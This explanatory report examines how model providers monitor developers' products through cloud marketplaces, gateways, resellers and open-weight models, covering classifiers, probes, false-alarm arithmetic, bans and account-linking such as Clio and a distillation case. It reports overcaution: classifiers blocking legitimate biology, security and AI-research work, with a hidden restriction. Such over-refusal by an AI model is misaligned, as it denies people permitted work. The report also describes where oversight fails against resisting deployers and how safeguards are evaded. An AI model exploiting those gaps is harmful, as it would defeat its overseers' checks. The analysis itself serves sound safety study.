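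Both companies may have been telling the truth. A toy company can buy its electronics and software from a supplier, and the supplier may hold the account with the model provider. The rabbit's requests could also come through a cloud company or a reseller. In either case, OpenAI could search its customer list for Alilo's name or web domain and find nothing, even if the rabbit used one of its models. Or the packaging may have been wrong, perhaps because somebody in marketing used "ChatGPT" to mean any chatbot.

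OpenAI could have investigated this by buying one of the toy rabbits. An employee could ask it for something nobody else is likely to want, such as a song about a purple ferry with a cough, and then search recent requests for those words. If the search found them, the API key used for the request would identify an account. Finding nothing would prove much less, because the toy's software might have reworded the question, OpenAI might not have stored the request, or a cloud company might have run the model on its own machines.

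### Clouds, gateways and resellers

An intermediary is a company that passes requests between the developer and the model provider. The most established are cloud marketplaces, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, where a business can rent models along with its other computing services. A bank that has used Amazon's servers for years can add a model to its existing bill without negotiating a new contract. The model provider may know much less about the bank than Amazon does.

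How much less a model provider sees when requests come through another company depends on the arrangement. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own platform, with billing and sign-in through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic keeps a list of each workspace's users on the ordinary Claude API, but according to AWS, the Amazon version has no such list, and customers give their staff access through Amazon's permission system.

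Anthropic's oversight also varies with the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the company's most capable models and sets special rules for them wherever they are sold, including on all three marketplaces. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, even when a customer has special permission not to have its data stored. The list includes Claude Fable 5.2 but not Claude Haiku 5.5, a fast model that a toy maker might well prefer. Models not on the list stay under the customer's existing agreement. Anthropic could therefore give less attention to a talking toy than to a programming assistant, even if both makers buy their models through the same marketplace.

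An intermediary can add checks as well as remove information. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Google runs its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse material on images sent to Claude models on its cloud, separately from Anthropic's filtering.

Gateways are lighter services that connect a developer to many providers' models through one account. Poe, for instance, lets its subscribers use Claude without an Anthropic key. Poe forwards requests to the provider "with minimal transformation", according to its *Create message (Anthropic)*. Bramble's system prompt would therefore reach Anthropic largely intact, but the toy maker's account would be with Poe, so Anthropic would have to go through Poe to ask who used the bear.

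Some gateways preserve a little more information. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* describes how a developer can have the gateway pass on a code for each end user. In *User tracking*, OpenRouter promises to send providers a hashed identity and never the original. If the developer sends no code, all its users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the developer's whole account. The provider can then tell the gateway's customers apart, but it still doesn't have their names or phone numbers.

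Anthropic partly addresses this by letting a company that resells access to Claude register a profile for each business it supplies, including the business's name if known, and attach the profile to the requests. The reseller can also ask Anthropic to bill the business directly, if the business has linked its own Anthropic account and agreed. Requiring resellers to use these profiles would fill much of the gap, but gateways would have good reason to object, since they would be giving Anthropic their customer lists while competing with it to sell to developers.

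Unauthorised resellers hide their customers on purpose. Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, investigated this trade in July 2026. Some sellers open accounts under false details to collect free credit, then pool the accounts and sell access to them, often at 70–90% below subscription prices. Their customers include people in countries where the provider doesn't offer its service. The seller's software sends each request through one of the pooled accounts, so one developer's requests may be spread across several false identities. If the provider closes those accounts, the seller can open more.

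This is also risky for the end user. The seller can read every prompt, and Okta warns that it may leak or sell the prompts, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. If a toy maker bought access this way to save money, an anonymous seller could read what children said to their toy bears.

### Models outside the provider's reach

Some customers want to run a model on machines they control. A defence ministry, for example, might run one on a classified network with no connection to the internet. The provider would know which organisation it had supplied, and it could test the model and train restrictions into it before handing it over. After that, it would see no requests. It could learn of a violation only from the customer or a leak, and could then refuse to supply the next version.

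With an open-weight model, there may not even be a contract. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model. A toy maker could run one on a rented server or, if it were small enough, inside the bear. Ansari points out that when such a model runs on somebody's own machine, there is no shared system through which anyone could monitor it. People can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer may attach a licence with rules about children, but it doesn't receive any requests to check and cannot take back the copies.

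An open-weight model gives the child more privacy, because the child's words go to one fewer company, or to none if the model runs inside the toy. A careful toy maker might choose one for that reason, but a careless one might choose it because it is cheap, and one that a model provider has banned might choose it because no provider could cut it off again.

The table compares these routes. "Provider" means the company that made the model.

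| Route | Who can see the content | Who knows the customer | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The developer and the provider | The provider, as far as its sign-up checks go | The provider |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company's systems, and the provider's for some models | Mainly the cloud company | The cloud company, and the provider where its own enforcement applies |
| Gateway | The gateway and the provider | The gateway; the provider may get only a code | The gateway; the provider can block a code or the gateway's account |
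| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller and whoever runs the model | The reseller, if anyone | The reseller; the provider can close the pooled accounts it finds |
| Customer-run or classified network | The customer | The customer and the provider that supplied it | The customer; the provider can withhold new versions |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Any hosting company; often nobody else | Any hosting company; otherwise only whoever runs it |

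### When the developer does not cooperate

Ansari assessed how much oversight of models in use is already technically possible. Ansari's taxonomy has twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verifying that the monitoring is accurate, and seven for enforcement. Fifteen already have working commercial technology at a major provider, including metering each request, linking requests to an account, filtering answers and suspending a customer. Of the other five, two need further engineering, two need research and one is speculative. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

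Ansari warns that the figure of fifteen out of twenty assumes a cooperative deployer. In this taxonomy a deployer is a firm that puts a model into use or builds it into a product, so the toy maker is one. Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against deployers who resist. Nine of the twenty are adequate against a deployer with few resources, two against one with moderate resources, and none against a state. Thirteen are adequate against an end user with few resources. Providers have better tools for stopping a misbehaving user than a misbehaving developer, largely because the developer controls the software around the model and can move to its own machines.

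The two mechanisms that still work against a moderately well-resourced deployer both rely on cryptography. In one, the provider signs the model's reasoning and tool requests so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. In the other, secure hardware proves which model produced an answer, though none of the four large services that Ansari examined yet offers this through its API. Neither would help Bramble's listeners much, because neither shows who made the request. None of the twenty mechanisms is designed to establish an end user's age.

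A small toy company may have left out the end-user codes because they were optional and the launch was late, rather than out of hostility. A provider could refuse requests without codes from any account that had declared a product for children, and could also ask for an age band. A company that wanted to keep its access would probably comply within a few days. But the children would lose some privacy, because a provider that can tell one toy bear from another can also follow what one child says to a bear for as long as it keeps the records.

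## Classifiers, false alarms and the decision to act

Anyone who read a week of Bramble's requests would probably work out that children were talking to the bear. But a provider that receives millions of requests a day can't hire enough people to read them all, so classifiers screen them first and staff see only a small share.

### How a classifier scores a request

A classifier usually gives each request or answer a score, often between 0 and 1, which should rise with the likelihood that the text breaks a particular rule. The provider picks a threshold and treats everything above it as a possible violation. Suppose a child asks Bramble how matches work, and a classifier for dangerous activities scores the exchange at 0.4. The provider would block the answer if the threshold were 0.3, but at 0.8 it would let the answer through, along with some exchanges that really are dangerous. Raising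 the threshold produces fewer false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags) but more misses, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

A classifier score of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that 40 in 100 exchanges with that score are dangerous. To choose a threshold, a provider can run the classifier on conversations the provider believes are harmless and count the flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set several of the thresholds so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

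Some classifiers are language models that read the text and return a verdict. They cope fairly well with unfamiliar wording but are expensive to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn that checking every exchange this way could double a provider's costs if the checking model is as capable as the main one. Their team at Google DeepMind studied a cheaper kind of classifier called a probe. As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small formula that turns them into a score. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. Because the main model has to compute the activations anyway, a probe costs over 10,000 times less than a second language model.

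A provider can check the request before the model answers, or the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic's newer classifiers score the answer together with the request, because an answer like "add the second one slowly and keep it cool" could be about custard or explosives, depending on the request. If the score passes the threshold partway through, the answer stops there. To keep a single odd word from stopping an answer, Cunningham's team trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

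### A cheap check followed by a slower one

Providers can save money by running a cheap check on everything and a slower one only on what looks suspicious. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues recommend, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The probe can have a low threshold because its flags only lead to a second check. The final score for flagged exchanges combines both results, with slightly more weight on the probe's. This works better than combining two language-model classifiers because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

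The team tried the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's original version, from early 2025, had refused 0.38% and added 23% to the computing needed to run the model.

The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the new design look more precise than it is. In the team's own comparison, a system of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. Adding the probe made the two-stage system about eight times cheaper and harder to bypass, but slightly more likely to refuse. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken refusals and covers only the weapons classifier.

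Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. Their system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and has Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. OpenAI also uses two checks for biology, but the first only detects the topic, so a biology teacher's questions would keep going to the second check, while an invoicing firm's requests would rarely get that far.

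### Measured error rates

Google DeepMind's tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks. The ordinary requests in the table were mainly about coding. Experts supplied the harmless security questions and chose ones that resemble requests for help with an attack. One was a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

| Check | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short attack requests missed | Attacks over several turns missed |
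|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| The team's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |

Pro wrongly flagged half as many security questions as Flash but missed nearly twice as many short attacks. All three flagged harmless security questions at least nine times as often as ordinary requests, so a single false-positive rate for all traffic would understate how often security workers are wrongly flagged.

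Error rates also depend on the length of the text. One probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% of those in very long prompts full of code. The probe the team selected missed only 3% of attacks in the long prompts. A provider that had tested the weaker probe only on short prompts might have thought it adequate, but it would have missed most attacks in a product that sends whole code libraries.

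System cards, which providers publish about new models, often report how the model responds without the classifiers that run alongside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, the model responded safely to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. In the Claude app, where Anthropic adds its own safety instructions, it responded safely to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones. A developer that writes no safety instructions therefore gets a model that responds safely to fewer harmful requests but also refuses fewer harmless ones.

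Anthropic tested its cyber classifiers separately. They caught essentially all the harmful examples in its coverage test but still blocked more harmless defensive coding than the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 did.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day and the base rate, the share that is harmful, is 1 in 100,000, or 100 requests a day. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests would produce 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, would be under 1%.

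If b is the base rate, c is the share of harmful requests that the check catches, and f is its false-positive rate, then:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

When b is much smaller than f, as it is here, false alarms far outnumber true ones. Catching every harmful request instead of 95% would add only five true alarms a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones.

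The 0.1% roughly matches the rates Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured. The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is an assumption. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, nearly half of the same check's alarms would be true.

Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, and a person then spends ten minutes on each remaining request.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Precision | Human review per day |
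|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% | About 1,680 hours |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% | About 31 hours |

Reviewing everything the first check flags would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. Adding the second check would cut that to four people, but the provider would miss about 14 of the 100 harmful requests instead of five. Without the second check, 99 out of 100 alarms sent to reviewers would be false, and reviewers could easily start dismissing them without reading closely. Banks have the same problem with alerts about suspicious payments.

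The 1% is the most optimistic number in this example, because the first check's false alarms look more harmful than typical harmless requests. If the second check kept 14% of those false alarms, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged security questions, about 1,400 would remain. Precision would fall to around 6%, and the provider would need about 250 hours of review a day.

Running two checks in a row reduces false alarms because both must agree. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes defence in depth, in which developers layer several safeguards so that one may work where another fails. This catches more violations, but it also produces more false alarms if any layer can raise an alarm on its own. Anthropic can run several classifiers on one conversation. Ten independent classifiers with a false-positive rate of 0.1% each would together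 flag about 1% of harmless requests.

How many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more attack is partly a value judgement. In choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the miss rate. With those weights, one missed attack in the example above still counts as much as 10,000 false alarms on ordinary requests, because harmless requests are far more common than attacks. One percentage point more false positives means 100,000 extra false alarms, while one percentage point more misses means one extra missed attack. They gave the false-positive rate on security questions much less weight than either, so their system accepts more false alarms about security workers by design.

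### Judging a developer by its flags

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest developer that sends 10,000 requests a day would draw about ten false flags a day, and a hobbyist who sends 20 requests a day would draw about one every seven weeks. If the provider suspended any account with ten flags in a week, it would probably suspend the honest developer within a day or two, but a hobbyist who sent one harmful request every day would never reach the limit.

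The provider should therefore compare the number of flags with the number of requests. It should expect ten flags in 10,000 requests from an innocent developer, but ten in 50 are a reason to look at the account that day. The number of flags will also vary by chance. An innocent developer that averages ten a day could easily get five or 15, but 40 would be hard to explain by chance.

Even the rate can be misleading, because classifiers make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Suppose a company trains security staff, and its students' questions resemble those in Google DeepMind's test. At a false-positive rate of 6.7%, its 10,000 requests a day would produce about 670 false flags. If the provider had asked at sign-up what the product was for, it could compare the company with other security trainers instead of the average customer.

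A large developer's traffic can also hide a real violation. If a homework helper normally draws ten false flags a day and one pupil starts sending three harmful requests a day through it, the total rises to about 13, which looks like ordinary variation. With end-user codes, the provider could see that three of the flags came from the same person.

### What classifiers miss in developers' products

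Classifiers work best on content that is dangerous whoever receives it, such as instructions for making a weapon. In many products, though, the harm depends on who is listening. "Hold the match near the wick until it catches" is useful to an adult lighting a candle and dangerous to a five-year-old alone in her bedroom. A classifier that reads only the answer can't tell which of them is listening. One that also reads Bramble's system prompt could, if the toy maker has stated the child's age honestly and the provider has trained the classifier on a rule about children and fire.

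Better models may help. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reports that it responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request. OpenAI also reports that it applies age limits more consistently to users under 18. But a model can apply those limits only if it has some indication that the user is under 18.

Anthropic's child-safety tests show how much can depend on the system prompt. With no system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave safe responses to 99.9% of single harmful requests. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually steered it towards harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout 84% of the time through the API and every time in the Claude app. Results in real use should be better, because Anthropic ran these tests without its classifiers. A developer could also write instructions as good as the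 app's. But products for children have to use the API, where the model did worse.

Other bad answers break no rule that a classifier could look for. Suppose a tenant asks a housing charity's chatbot how long she has to respond to an eviction notice, and it answers 30 days when the legal deadline is 14. She could lose her home because of that answer, but it has nothing to do with weapons, malware or abuse. To catch the mistake, a classifier would need accurate information about the housing law where she lives, and the provider would need to be willing to check its customers' answers for accuracy. A classifier built to detect one kind of misconduct also doesn't detect related kinds. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for instance, don't cover ordinary fraud and scams.

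Anthropic's reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children also suggest that some harms are easier to detect than others. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching images against databases of known abuse material, and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new images. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. Such cases may be rarer, but recognising them also requires judging what somebody means, which is much harder than matching a picture.

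### Researchers whom classifiers block

Published false-positive rates leave out some of the people classifiers inconvenience most, because providers block some legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems; low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible computers; and benign uses, such as debugging and installing patches. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 were meant to block everything in the first two groups and also blocked much of the third.

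An attacker and a hired penetration tester may send identical requests, and the provider can't tell from the request whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". If a classifier is intended to block such requests, its refusals of authorized testers would not count as false positives.

Anthropic also blocks requests that it thinks are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon's researchers found a way round the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs,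 because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

The restrictions on Fable 5 were even broader in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It judged that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85% in its tests. People could then ask Fable 5 about their lab results or biology homework, but not about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

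Those limits still rule out most professional biology research and drug development. Legitimate research can look very much like preparation for an attack. Making a live vaccine means growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Researchers can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for looser restrictions, but until they are approved, wording their requests better is unlikely to help much.

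At first, AI researchers couldn't tell when a safeguard was affecting them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on work to develop advanced language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It apologised after complaints and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it expected to block harmless requests more often while it improved the classifiers. Researchers would at least know about these blocks and could complain.

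OpenAI also expects to block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that, before releasing Astra, the company warned of mistaken flags for cyber misuse.

### From a flag to a ban

How sure a provider needs to be before it acts depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly suspending a developer does ten times as much harm as leaving a real violator connected until somebody can investigate, the provider should suspend only when it is more than about 91% sure of a violation. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of alarms were true after the first check, and 46% were true after the second. Neither result would justify a suspension without further evidence, but both could justify a milder response.

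The mildest responses affect a single answer. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the model away from producing it. A developer may then see its product behave oddly without knowing why. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the answer. With Fable 5, it usually sends a blocked request to a less capable model. If the classifier was wrong, this does much less damage than a refusal.

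A human reviewer can then look at the surrounding conversation, the system prompt and what the developer said about its product. The reviewer may need only ten minutes to recognise a novelist's murder scene, but that probably isn't long enough to decide whether a security company had permission to test a hospital's network. If the provider hasn't kept the text, the reviewer may have little more than the classifier's score and category.

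If the violation seems real but not urgent, the provider can warn the developer and give it time to fix the problem. OpenAI typically allows seven days. An honest developer may be able to explain the flags, add a filter or remove one of its own users. But a warning also gives a dishonest developer time to prepare another account, so a provider has good reason to skip it when the violation is severe.

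A provider can also throttle an account, limiting how many requests it can send in a given time. This would slow somebody producing thousands of scam messages, but it would do little about a toy that gives a child a single dangerous answer. If the violations come from one person who has an end-user code, blocking that code would be more precise.

Suspending a developer cuts off all its users at once. Suppose three people misuse a stress-coaching app with 40,000 users, and the provider suspends the developer's account. Someone describing a panic attack at two in the morning would get an error message, and she and the developer might not know why. A large firm can perhaps switch to another provider within minutes, but a small one may have built its whole product around one model.

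Sometimes a provider should cut off access for all of a product's users. If a toy bear has started talking to children about sex, most parents would rather it stopped talking while the company investigates. The provider needs to find out whether the problem comes from a few users or from the product itself. If it comes from a few users, the provider should usually start with their codes and a call to the developer. If the product is at fault, every child who has the toy is at risk, and waiting seven days would be hard to defend.

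A ban ends the developer's access altogether. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaking its terms of service, or for signing up from an unsupported country. The account holder can log in and fill out an appeal form, and Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but gives no deadline. A slow reply may be worse for a developer whose product has stopped working than for someone who uses the Claude app to plan holidays, because the developer could lose most of its customers even if the appeal succeeds.

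People who use a developer's product have fewer ways to complain. In Anthropic's own apps, users can report a mistaken block with a thumbs-down or a feedback command. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports and automated detection as the two main ways of finding violations on the services that the EU law covers. Bramble has no thumbs-down button, so the provider will hear about a mistake only if the toy maker notices it and reports it.

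### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table compares its latest figures with those in its *Platform Security* (2025) and its report for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
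| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The number of bans hasn't risen steadily. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives only 690,000 for the first half of 2025, with 35,000 appeals. The totals may not all cover the same things. Anthropic's explanations of the figures up to mid-2025 mention only usage policy violations, while the later ones also mention its terms of service and supported-country rules. Some of the increase in 2026 could come from sellers who open accounts in bulk, but Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason, so the published totals can't show this.

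The share of successful appeals roughly tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it reviewed appeals more carefully, or that more of the people who appealed were innocent. A false-positive rate for bans would be the share of all innocent accounts that Anthropic banned. The 10.6% figure is not the classifiers' false-positive rate, because calculating that rate would require knowing how many innocent accounts there were.

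Reversals don't show what share of the bans were wrong, because users appealed only about 3.5% of the bans in the first half of 2026. Some innocent users will have given up or opened another account, and some guilty ones will have appealed anyway. Reviewers can also uphold a wrong ban or reverse a correct one. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, about 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. Neither assumption is very plausible, and the published figures don't narrow the range much.

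The totals also don't separate developers from people who use the Claude app. Banning one person and banning a toy company with 100,000 bears each count as one banned account. Anthropic could estimate how often its bans were mistaken by picking a few hundred at random, including ones that nobody had appealed, and asking reviewers who hadn't seen the first decision to judge them again. It could do this separately for developers and publish how many end users each mistaken ban had cut off.

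## Finding patterns across many requests and accounts

A reviewer who examines one account at a time can judge every conversation correctly and still miss misuse spread across many accounts. Anthropic once found a large group of conversations in which many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, since shops and bloggers want keywords too. Staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated network using the free version of Claude to produce spam, and removed it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the case and the tool Anthropic used to find it.

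Some content is harmful only in quantity. One enthusiastic review of a kettle is harmless, but 6,000 of them from 300 accounts are probably meant to deceive shoppers. Some rules don't concern content at all. A reseller that breaks its agreement may send only harmless requests, which gives a classifier nothing to flag.

A cyberattack can also consist of many ordinary-looking steps. In its *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic worries less about AI writing exploits at scale than about attackers using it at every stage of an attack to work faster and with fewer resources. An early stage, such as listing a company's public servers, can look like routine maintenance. Anthropic gives the actors it sees abusing AI the label "Generative Threat Group", which presumably lets staff collect evidence from different accounts and months.

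### Signals that link accounts

To find a network, a provider compares accounts and looks for things they share. Every match can have an innocent explanation.

| What the accounts share | What it may suggest | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A payment card | One person is paying for accounts under several names | A parent company pays for its subsidiaries |
| A network address | The accounts run on the same machines | A university sends everybody's traffic through one address |
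| Timing | One program controls the accounts | Many firms schedule their jobs for midnight |
| A system prompt | One developer runs them all | Several developers copied the same tutorial |
| High volume on a narrow subject | Somebody is collecting answers in bulk | Several firms are clearing a backlog of invoices |

Combining several signals makes the evidence stronger, but a large provider should still expect coincidences. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n accounts, so a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If one in a billion unrelated pairs matched on card, address and timing, the provider would wrongly link about 500 pairs.

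Signals also tend to occur together. Students on the same course may share a university's network address, paste in the same assignment and start on it the night before it is due. The course explains all three matches, so together they are not much stronger evidence than one.

A mistaken link can be harder to correct than a mistaken flag. If a provider closes a whole network of accounts, it also closes any innocent account it wrongly linked to the others. The owner can reread every request and find nothing that explains the ban, so an appeal is hard to write.

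### The accounts that copied Claude

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese AI laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accuses them of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and considers the campaigns a breach of its terms.

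The totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account. If spread over three months, that would be about seven a day, which is not unusual for one person. The accounts must have varied a great deal, but the average shows why a limit on each account's traffic might not have caught them.

Their requests could also look ordinary. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data, which any consultancy might write. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Even this pattern isn't proof. An exam board that used Claude to mark 50,000 essays against one set of criteria would also send many repetitive requests, and Anthropic lists grading against set criteria among the tasks that DeepSeek wanted.

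Anthropic linked the accounts mainly through information other than the text of the exchanges. DeepSeek's accounts, which were used for over 150,000 exchanges, shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic then used details attached to the requests to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various kinds for more than 3.4 million exchanges, and details attached to its requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, was MiniMax's. Anthropic identified it through similar details and the infrastructure behind the accounts, and checked the timing against MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

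The laboratories often used unauthorised resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers, some of whom may have had nothing to do with any laboratory.

Outsiders cannot check the evidence, because Anthropic described it without publishing the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the laboratories and supports US export controls on chips, which it defends in the same announcement. None of the laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Still, details in the requests that point to particular employees are much better evidence than shared timing alone.

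Anthropic gives no start date for any of the campaigns, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but doesn't say this about the other two. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Closing the accounts could stop further copying, but the laboratories would still have the answers they had already collected.

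### How Clio groups conversations

A search for shared cards or repeated prompts finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Clio, the tool that found the keyword network, is meant to find uses that nobody at Anthropic expected. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, according to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Claude reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. If the sample included Bramble's conversation about the moon, Claude's answer might be "answer a young child's question about the moon in the character of a toy bear", without the child's name. An ordinary program can record simpler facts, such as the number of turns.

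Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A request to help a toy rabbit explain rainbows would probably be near the moon question, even though the two share few words.

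Next, Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude removes any remaining group whose description reveals private details. Finally, Clio sorts the groups into broader categories, so staff can start with a broad category such as "writing assistance" and work down to a specific group, such as help with a dark comedy. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices.

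In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics, Clio placed 94% under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly across 18 topics. The test itself may explain part of that drop, because some of the harmful topics overlapped and Claude was evasive when it wrote the conversations.

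People also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of what the user had asked for in a long conversation. A separate check found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in the groups where Clio had put them.

The privacy protections did well in Anthropic's own tests but less well under deliberate attack. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient conversations they targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult in practice to be worth the effort. It also paid for $1,000 of Claude use by privacy specialists at Imperial College London,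 who tried for two weeks to identify users from its published results and failed.

### Research runs and safety investigations

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its staff see the groups but never the conversations. Clio discards groups drawn from too few accounts, so it can miss a product with many users. If 100,000 children talk to Bramble through the toy maker's account, they count as one account, and Clio would discard a group made up only of their conversations. If 50 toy companies built similar bears, Clio might keep the group, and Anthropic would learn that talking toys had become a common use. The public would probably still not hear of it, because Anthropic left all API customers out of both the results it published in 2024 and the data it opened to outside researchers in 2026.

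For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Anthropic also runs Clio on part of the API traffic for these investigations, but excludes certain customers, including trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to store. How well Clio protects privacy therefore depends on what Anthropic is using it for. This is hard to avoid, because investigators need to identify accounts in order to close them.

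Besides the keyword network, such investigations uncovered accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role play, and several that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff reviewed conversations before removing the accounts. Anthropic doesn't automatically close accounts that Clio has put in a suspicious group.

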